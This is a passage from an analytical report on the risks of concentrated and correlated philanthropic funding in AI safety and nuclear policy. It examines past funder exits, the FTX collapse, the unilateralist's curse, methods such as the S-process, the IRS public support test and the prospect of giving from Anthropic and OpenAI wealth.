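Replacing the money proved harder than Toma expected. In June 2022 she forecast a gap of only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy had announced a nuclear programme that would give around $10 million. Longview was relying on the FTX Future Fund for that money, so the field was counting on another fortune to replace its main funder, without knowing how fragile that fortune was. FTX collapsed that November, and Longview had only about $500,000 to spend on nuclear policy in 2023.

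A partial replacement came in 2025, when Longview, the Carnegie Corporation and two other funders formed a consortium. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reports that the $10.2 million was for two years. That is about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. The first round drew nearly 500 applications, and the consortium awarded $5.4 million of the more than $68 million requested in promising proposals, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) reports that Carnegie also gave $8.2 million to 20 organisations in January 2026. But much of this money is not new, because Carnegie was already one of the field's largest funders when MacArthur left.

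If new donors replaced a third of MacArthur's $15 million, the field's foundation funding fell by about 21 percent. At the same replacement rate, losing Coefficient's expected $1 billion in 2026 would reduce the listed AI safety funding by 36 percent.

MacArthur had become so important partly because other funders had already left. An opinion article in The Hill lists seven foundations, including Ford, Rockefeller and Hewlett, as having given up on gradual arms control. The list is not fully reliable, because it includes the Skoll Foundation, which told Inside Philanthropy that it had no plans to change its nuclear work. Still, it shows that a field can end up with one main funder without anyone intending it, as the other donors leave.

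### The Olin Foundation's planned closure

The John M. Olin Foundation closed in 2005 because its founder, who died in 1982, had asked the trustees he knew to spend all its money within about a generation. He feared that later trustees would spend it on causes he opposed. Two of the foundation's best-known grantees, the Federalist Society and the law and economics centre at Harvard that bears Olin's name, are still operating more than 20 years after it closed.

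Advance notice of the funder's exit helped, but many of MacArthur's grantees struggled despite having nearly three years of it. Olin's grantees also had better access to other sources of funding. Law schools can pay professors from tuition and endowments, and the Federalist Society had other donors as well as members whose careers benefited from it. Most nuclear policy groups have no students to charge, and their work does not help anyone make money.

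A funder can protect a grantee permanently by giving it an endowment, but this is expensive. If an organisation spends 5 percent of its endowment a year, replacing Tierney's $335,000 grant would take $6.7 million. Replacing all of MacArthur's $15 million a year would take $300 million, ten times the foundation's final round. Chang and colleagues report that one grantee planned to use its last award to endow a nuclear policy fellowship.

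Selection on success probably flatters Olin somewhat, since small groups that folded after 2005 left little trace.

### Good Ventures' narrower list of causes

In 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, made a limited change in strategy. It decided to drop a handful of smaller causes and, by default, to stop expanding into new ones. The dropped causes made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants, and it planned to keep increasing its giving to the others. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, apologised to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise and for not anticipating it better.

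A small percentage of a large budget can be most of a small field's income. Five percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025 would be $50 million, more than all private donors together used to give to nuclear policy.

The decision also showed that Tuna and Moskovitz had the final say. Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended grants in these areas, so a grantee could satisfy the people who evaluated its work and still lose its funding because the two donors had other priorities. Some newer donors might have filled the gap, including the Navigation Fund, which is supported by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and was starting to make larger grants around then. There appears to be no public tally of how much of the lost money it or anyone else replaced.

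### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, in its first year. By September it had awarded $160 million across all its causes, according to Fortune (2022). On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the fund's staff announced that they had resigned and that the fund would probably not honour its commitments.

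Some university researchers never got the money the fund had promised them, and others tried to return their grants before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by ABI. Those grants were at risk because prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and a bankruptcy court can sometimes make the recipients of such money give it back. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had received more than $100,000 each. MacArthur's grantees could spend everything they had been given without this risk.

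FTX's funding for AI safety is easy to exaggerate. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI* cites a *New York Times* figure of more than $530 million that FTX and its associates had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. This figure covers investments as well as grants, and FTX had bought $500 million of shares in Anthropic. If the total includes that purchase, the other organisations shared only about $30 million. The grant records may also be too high. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* warns that the fund may never have paid some of the money it had announced.

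Thirty million dollars was still a lot for such a young field, and some people had left jobs or started projects because of it. But Ahmed and colleagues noted that the field kept going. Several new grantmakers, including Lightspeed Grants and Meta Charity Funders, started in 2023. The damage stayed limited mainly because Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, was still there. If Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, left, AI safety would have no comparable funder to fall back on.

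Grantees with other income coped better. Fortune reports that a Bankman-Fried family foundation put payments due to the investigative news organisation ProPublica in 2023 and 2024 on hold. ProPublica's leaders told staff they would use other resources to keep the work going.

The scandal has far outlasted the loss of money. The *Stanford Review* was still citing Longview's FTX funding nearly four years after the bankruptcy.

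### Correlated funding

Several funders offer less protection than their number suggests if they could all lose their money at once. Funding from formally separate funders is correlated when it depends on the same assets and would therefore rise or fall together.

Much of the new money that AI safety groups expect depends on shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, The Next Web reports. If the owners gave away 10 percent a year, that would be $37 billion, though only part would go to AI safety. Ransohoff thought annual giving could approach $100 billion if the companies doubled in value and donors gave faster, but it could also fall just as steeply.

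Anthropic's public share offering in November 2026 made this wealth easier to give away but no less risky, because its value still depends on the price of the shares when they are sold. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity.

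Suppose three funders each give a policy field $100 million a year. AI shares then fall by 80 percent, and the funders whose wealth is in those shares cut their grants by the same proportion.

| Funders whose wealth is in AI shares | Field's income after the crash | Fall in income |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | 0% |
| One | $220 million | 27% |
| Two | $140 million | 53% |
| Three | $60 million | 80% |

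Before the crash, the Herfindahl index is the same in every row because it measures how the money is divided among funders, not where it comes from. It gives three effective funders, as it does for AI safety in 2026. If two of the three funders hold AI shares, the third supplies 71 percent of the income after the crash, and the effective number of funders drops to 1.8. A crash would therefore also make the field more dependent on the remaining funder.

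Correlation between funders' fortunes raises the chance of a severe loss even when it does not change the average loss. If two fortunes each have a 10 percent chance of crashing in a given year, the chance that both crash that year is 1 percent if they are unrelated and 10 percent if they consist of the same shares.

An 80 percent fall would be extreme, but the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 78 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Most funders also own other assets, which would reduce their losses, and many foundations base their grants on average assets over several years. With a three-year average, income in the two-funder case would be 18 percent lower in the first year, 36 percent lower in the second and the full 53 percent lower in the third. That would give grantees about as much time to adjust as MacArthur gave its own.

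In October 2026 Austin Chen of Manifund asked what a crash in AI shares would do to safety funding. One answer is that funding may matter less then. If investors sold because AI progress had stalled, dangerous systems would be further away and the field could safely shrink for a while. AI companies might also pay researchers less, which would let the field hire more of them with each remaining dollar.

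This is reassuring only if stalled progress causes the crash. Shares can also collapse because competition erodes companies' profits, even as the technology keeps improving. Internet use kept growing after 2000, although many internet companies failed. A serious AI accident could be worse, because it might destroy much of the companies' value just when governments most needed independent experts. The Next Web makes this point about funding for audits of AI companies.

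Experts who leave during a slump may not be available when they are needed again. MacArthur announced its exit a year before Russia invaded Ukraine, and the consortium that partly replaced it did not begin work until three years after the invasion.

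## Ways to diversify funding, and their costs

Diversification here means spreading a field's money across funders who decide independently and whose wealth does not rise and fall together. The number of donors is a poor measure of this, because ten donors who all follow one adviser amount to one decision-maker, and ten whose fortunes are all in AI shares could cut their grants at the same time.

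| | Wealth of Tuna and Moskovitz | Other wealth |
|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient's staff choose** | Most of Coefficient's grants | Other donors' gifts to Coefficient's pooled funds |
| **Someone else chooses** | Moskovitz's gifts through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Government research grants |

Funders who decide independently reduce agenda and selection effects, because a proposal that one dislikes can go to another. Funders with separate sources of wealth protect grantees if one fortune collapses. A new source of money may bring only one of these benefits. Tuna told Stanford PACS that many donors are reluctant to build their own foundations and strategies, and that Coefficient offers them pooled funds, research and grants ready to fund. This arrangement saves donors years of work, but it adds wealth without adding an independent decision-maker.

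### The argument for a second Coefficient

In July 2026 Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, asked readers to imagine two versions of 2027, one in which Coefficient Giving is twice as big and one with two organisations of Coefficient's present size. Lewars prefers the second, although the total is the same in both. On the 2026 estimates for AI safety, the first version would have 2.0 effective funders and the second 3.8.

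His argument has six premises:

1. Many grantees could not find another funder to replace Coefficient as their largest backer.
2. One programme officer's uncertain judgement can therefore decide whether a group survives. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea.
3. Every grantmaker has blind spots, and people in separate organisations are more likely to correct them than colleagues in one office.
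4. No funder is suited to every kind of grant. A $100 million grant needs different checks from a $100,000 one.
5. Coefficient and GiveWell cannot grow fast enough to spend the new AI fortunes well. They directed about $1.4 billion in 2025, and Lewars doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double in a year.
6. The benefits of a second large funder outweigh its costs.

The first premise is true of Redwood Research but less clearly true of mid-sized policy groups, which Longview or Macroscopic could afford to support. The strategy meetings are good evidence that grantees try to anticipate their funder, but not that grantees change their findings. The fifth premise supports hiring more grantmakers, but they could in principle work for Coefficient. Much of the case for separate organisations therefore depends on the third premise, which holds only if the second organisation hires people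 who think differently from those at the first.

Lewars also uses Warren Buffett as a cautionary tale. In 2006 Buffett pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation, and many people praised him for not building a rival. Lewars thinks a second foundation of similar size would have given grantees another place to seek funding. Buffett later excluded the Gates Foundation from his estate plans, and in 2026 he left it out of his mid-year gifts for the first time. A donor who gives through someone else's foundation can therefore still withdraw, though Lewars does not claim that Buffett did so mainly because he worried about concentration.

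Lewars would benefit if donors took his advice. He runs an advisory firm, Ultra Philanthropy, and manages a global health fund that gives about $3 million a year. He would like the fund to reach $50 million to $100 million. He discloses both interests and tells readers to discount his argument for them.

### Scarce grantmakers and duplicated work

A second funder like Coefficient would need experienced staff, and there are few to hire. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people work in AI safety grantmaking. If they gave away the $1.85 billion expected in 2026, each would be responsible for an average of $31 million to $62 million. The quickest way to staff a new funder would be to recruit from Coefficient, but that would slow Coefficient down and fill the new funder with people who share Coefficient's outlook.

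Lewars replies that there are capable people outside the effective altruism movement, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. They know how to assess an organisation and manage a grant. Few would know AI law or chip controls, so they would need training or specialist colleagues.

Good proposals may be scarce too. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that trouble hiring grantmakers had held back its giving. But when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. If this is also true of policy, a second funder would spend part of its budget competing to fund the same groups, at least until it had helped start new ones.

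Two funders also duplicate work. Both have to investigate the same applicant, and each may pay the full cost of a project without knowing that the other is paying too. They can avoid paying twice by sharing their plans, but if they also share their opinions, the second funder may copy the first.

### The unilateralist's curse

A more serious objection is that a harmful project needs only one funder to say yes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how such a project can go ahead even when everyone means well. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and became a disastrous pest.

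In their model, each funder estimates a project's value as its true value plus a random error, and pays for it if the estimate is above zero. With N funders, the chance that at least one pays is:

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

V is the project's true value, and F(−V) is the chance that a single funder's error is too small to make the project look worthwhile. Suppose the project is mildly harmful, with a V of −1, and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single funder turns the project down 84 percent of the time. Two independent funders both turn it down 71 percent of the time (0.84²), so the chance that at least one funds it rises from 16 to 29 percent.

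| Chance that someone funds the project | 1 funder | 2 funders | 4 funders | 15 funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good project (V = +1) | 84% | 97% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Harmful project (V = −1) | 16% | 29% | 50% | 93% |
| Very harmful project (V = −2) | 2% | 4% | 9% | 29% |

Adding a second funder raises the chance that a good project gets funded by 13 percentage points, and does the same for an equally harmful project. If the two kinds of project are equally common, the second funder makes no difference on balance. Going from two funders to four is a bad trade, because it raises a good project's chance by less than 3 points and a harmful one's by 21.

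Lewars accepts that the curse is serious but expects fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size, which he thinks is much safer than hundreds. He is right that fewer is safer, but in the model even fourteen funders deciding independently would fund the mildly harmful project 91 percent of the time. His stronger argument is that a few funders can talk to each other. If five funders decide by majority vote, the model has the harmful project funded only 3 percent of the time, far less often than with one funder.

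Bostrom and colleagues discuss several remedies besides voting. Funders could share their evidence, or each could demand a higher estimated value before acting alone. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two funders and 1 for four. Another remedy is a rule that only the tallest member of the group decides, so Lewars is mistaken when he writes that none of the paper's remedies gives the decision to a single person. The rule did well in the simulations, but Bostrom and colleagues find it unattractive because it offers no protection against that person's errors and few groups would accept it.

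Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history may not favour caution. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. But they suggest that people may simply remember the unilateral acts that turned out well. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the concession to defend people who act alone.

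The curse also weakens if funders learn from each other's behaviour, a possibility that *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explores. A funder who knows that four others turned a project down has reason to doubt its own enthusiasm. But AI safety funders seldom publish rejections, so a new funder may not know that others have already turned a proposal down.

Most policy grants pose little danger. A weak report on liability law, for example, mainly wastes money. The danger is much greater with a publicity stunt that could turn legislators against the whole field, or research that might help someone build a weapon. Funders could agree to vote on these riskier grants and decide on all others independently. Voting on every grant would mostly recreate a single funder, and unpopular ideas such as a pause in AI development might never get funded.

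### What each method can fix

| Method | Who chooses | Where the money comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-process | A panel of evaluators | A few donors | Evaluators' time and slow decisions |
| Regranting | Individuals with their own budgets | Often one pool | Light checks |
| Pooled funds | One staff | Several donors | No new decision-maker |
| Single-donor caps | Each donor, with limited weight | Several donors | Lost income |
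| Endowments | The grantee | Investments | About 20 years' money at once |
| Government grants | Officials and reviewers | Taxpayers | Political control |
| Small donors | The public | The public | Constant fundraising |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process divides one budget among evaluators who disagree:

1. Each evaluator estimates how useful the first dollar would be to each applicant, and how quickly further dollars would become less useful.
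2. A computer program gives each evaluator a share of the budget. It spends that share a little at a time on whichever applicant the evaluator values most, taking account of what the others have already given.
3. The evaluators discuss the provisional result and revise their estimates.
4. The donors make the final decision.

Suppose three evaluators have $1 million each. Two see no value in a campaign to pause AI development, and the third thinks it is the best applicant. A majority vote would give the campaign nothing, but the S-process could give it up to $1 million. The process is therefore a good way to correct for one funder's blind spots, but it exposes the fund to the unilateralist's curse. It can also be slow. The fund closed its 2026 rounds between April and July and scheduled its recommendations for September to November, though Lightcone Commons, which uses the same process, planned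 to decide its first round in two months.

Regranting is faster. Manifund gives individuals budgets to spend on their own judgement, often within days, and publishes the grants. It made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, while Coefficient's 226 listed AI grants averaged about $1.8 million. Small, quick grants suit people who have no organisation or track record, but regrantors may favour people they know. Regranting also gives no protection against a crash if all the budgets come from one fortune. The many regrantors in the FTX Future Fund's network all lost their budgets at the same time.

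A pooled fund supported by five donors with unrelated wealth can survive the loss of one of them, but its staff still choose every grant.

GiveWell protects its independence by limiting any single source to 20 percent of its operating budget. The cap does not cover money it passes on to other charities, so Coefficient could commit $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. Few AI policy groups could afford such a rule. The Tarbell Center, for example, has received 89 percent of its recorded grant money from Coefficient. If it had applied a 20 percent cap without finding other donors, its total would have fallen from $26.0 million to $3.6 million. A new group could start with a high cap and lower it by a few points each year as it finds other backers.

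An endowment makes a group independent of its donor, but a market crash can still hurt the group if the endowment holds the same shares as other funders. The donor also can no longer stop paying for bad work, and the same money could have supported 20 groups of that size for a year.

Government research money doesn't depend on any donor's fortune, and expert reviewers can choose the grants, but it is much less independent of politics. The Trump administration attacked the AI safety movement throughout the autumn of 2026, so researchers who study how to regulate AI would have been unwise to rely on its agencies for funding. Grants from several countries would reduce this risk.

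Small donors are the hardest for anyone to control, but a policy group needs many of them. Coefficient's grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is worth about $5.8 million a year. To replace it with $100 gifts, the institute would need more than 57,000 donors a year. Environmental groups have managed this, partly because many people already cared about the places they wanted to protect. A think tank that writes about technical standards would find it much harder, and might feel pressure to make its work more alarming.

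### Do these methods change what gets funded?

No published study appears to compare AI safety grants made under different funding methods with what would have happened without them. Manifund's average grant is smaller than Coefficient's, which suggests that regranting reaches smaller projects, but some of those projects might have found other funding.

Coefficient has written that it can usually point outside donors to opportunities it considers two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures makes. If so, some very good projects lack funding for reasons other than quality, which fits Good Ventures' decision in 2024 to leave certain causes. This is some indirect evidence that new donors can change what gets funded even when they use the same advisers. However, the multiple is Coefficient's own estimate, and Coefficient benefits when donors ask for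 its advice.

Moskovitz's gifts would allow a better test because his money supports AI safety through both Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators. Researchers could therefore compare two ways of choosing grantees while holding the donor constant. They would list every group that applied to both in 2026, count how often the decisions differed, and check whether the differences were related to something such as a group's support for a pause. If the two chose nearly the same groups, a separate panel would be adding paperwork but changing few decisions.

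### The public support test

American tax law gives charities their own reason to seek more donors. A charity that depends too heavily on a few may become a private foundation for tax purposes, which would bring it under the 1969 rules, including the penalty tax on lobbying. According to IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, most charities that live on donations must get at least one third of their support from the public, measured over five years. The calculation has three main steps:

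1. Add up all support over the five years, including investment income.
2. Count each private donor's gifts only up to 2 percent of that total. Grants from governments and other public charities generally count in full, as Public Counsel (2025), a legal aid organisation, explains.
3. Divide the amount that counts by the total.

Suppose a think tank receives $10 million over five years, $7 million from one foundation and $3 million from small donors. At most $200,000 from each donor counts as public support, so only $200,000 of the foundation's money counts. The small gifts count in full because none exceeds the limit. Public support is $3.2 million, or 32 percent of the total, just short of one third.

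The think tank could pass by raising about $195,000 more from small donors. It could also pass by refusing about $430,000 of the foundation's money, although this would leave it poorer and hardly more independent.

A charity that misses the one-third mark can still qualify as a public charity under the facts and circumstances test. The test requires at least 10 percent public support and a continuing effort to attract more. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists other evidence that helps, such as a board that represents the public or research that scholars widely use. The further a charity is above 10 percent, the less it has to prove, so a think tank at 32 percent would have a good chance of qualifying. It would explain its case on IRS Schedule A.

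An endowment can make the test harder to pass because its investment income raises total support without counting as public support. Under the regulation, an endowment from a few individuals also increases the charity's burden of proof. The IRS can exclude a large, unexpected gift from the calculation as an "unusual grant". EY (2025) describes a ruling in which the IRS agreed to do so even though the gift did not meet every factor.

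The bigger weakness concerns money that passes through other charities. Many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity. The donor gets a tax deduction immediately and later suggests who should receive the money. The sponsor legally owns the money but almost always follows the suggestion. *Case Made for Jettisoning Proposal to Change Public Support Regulation* explains that a grant from such an account counts as coming from the sponsor, so the full amount counts as public support.

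If the main donor in the example were a person who sent the same $7 million through a donor-advised fund, the think tank's public support would rise from 32 to 100 percent, even though the same person would still have chosen to give the money.

In 2017 the IRS proposed tracing grants from donor-advised funds back to the original donor, which would bring them under the 2 percent limit, according to the National Law Review. The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes many limits on political spending, objected that the change would be unconstitutional. The gap was still open in 2026, when Leff called it "egregious" in *Getting Donor-Advised Funds Regulation Right* and urged the Treasury or Congress to close it. Leff still thinks the funds are useful for ordinary donors because they make giving simpler and cheaper.

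The test can miss concentrated funding. The Horizon Institute, for example, received 58 percent of its recorded grants through charities that manage donors' accounts, so it would pass comfortably whether that money came from hundreds of people or from one.

Even without donor-advised funds, a charity can get up to about 68 percent of its support from one donor and still pass the public support test, as long as small donors give the rest. Every group in a field could therefore pass with the same main funder. The test encourages individual charities to look for more donors, but it does not measure how concentrated funding is across a field.

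### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest new source of grants will probably be wealth from AI companies. James Pollard of the Associated Press reports that the equity Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away is worth $112 billion at the price of the company's November share offering, an average of $16 billion each. A founder who gave away 5 percent of that average each year would distribute $800 million a year across all causes, not much less than Coefficient expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

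Suppose each of the seven founders gave $100 million a year to AI safety. Added to the 2026 estimates, these gifts would raise the effective number of funders from 3.0 to 5.4 if the founders decided independently, or to 4.0 if they acted as a single funder.

The founders' wealth is much less independent. Nearly all of it is in one company, and a fall in AI shares that reduced it would probably hurt the OpenAI Foundation too. The founders and the foundation would both be paying for research on rules that could change the value of their own shares. A think tank that proposed strict limits on training large models might hesitate to ask either for money, even if neither would object.

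Anthropic already funds policy advocacy. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants more openness from AI companies and tighter controls on chip exports, and opposes overriding state AI laws without a strong federal standard. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) describes the group's ties to two political committees, one for each party. Anthropic says it donated partly to draw attention to the debate. Some of these policies would burden Anthropic, but export controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors, so the gift is consistent with both sincere concern and self-interest.

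If stockholders approve, Anthropic will put the 5 percent of its shares it has pledged into a charitable fund. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by half above a baseline. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of the share offering, the first 5 percent would be worth $75 billion. Anthropic says none of this equity will pay for lobbying or political giving. But the company would wholly own the fund, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the fund's governance and recipients were still undecided. Unless Anthropic gives outsiders control of the fund, its grants will still be company money.

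The OpenAI Foundation raises a similar problem. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs its AI resilience programme. The foundation's grants would be more independent if people with no ties to OpenAI chose them, for example through an S-process. Selling some of the foundation's OpenAI shares would protect those grants from a crash in the company's value.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees could diversify funding more than the founders because there are so many of them. The company matches their gifts of shares with shares of its own, at other shareholders' expense, as Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. But busy employees may rely on the same few advisers. Alexander Berger of Coefficient said in July that his organisation might grow a lot but he did not expect it to be "overwhelmingly dominant". If many employees follow Coefficient's recommendations, its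 influence could grow even as its share of the money falls.

Gifts from AI company employees may also be hard to trace. Anthropic works with companies that provide donor-advised funds, which let donors stay anonymous. A policy group could receive most of its income from these employees, easily pass the public support test and publish a donor list that names only the sponsoring charities. It could ask anyone who gives more than a set amount to disclose their employer and any large holding of AI shares, but it would lose some gifts. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so groups still have time to adopt this rule before the money arrives.
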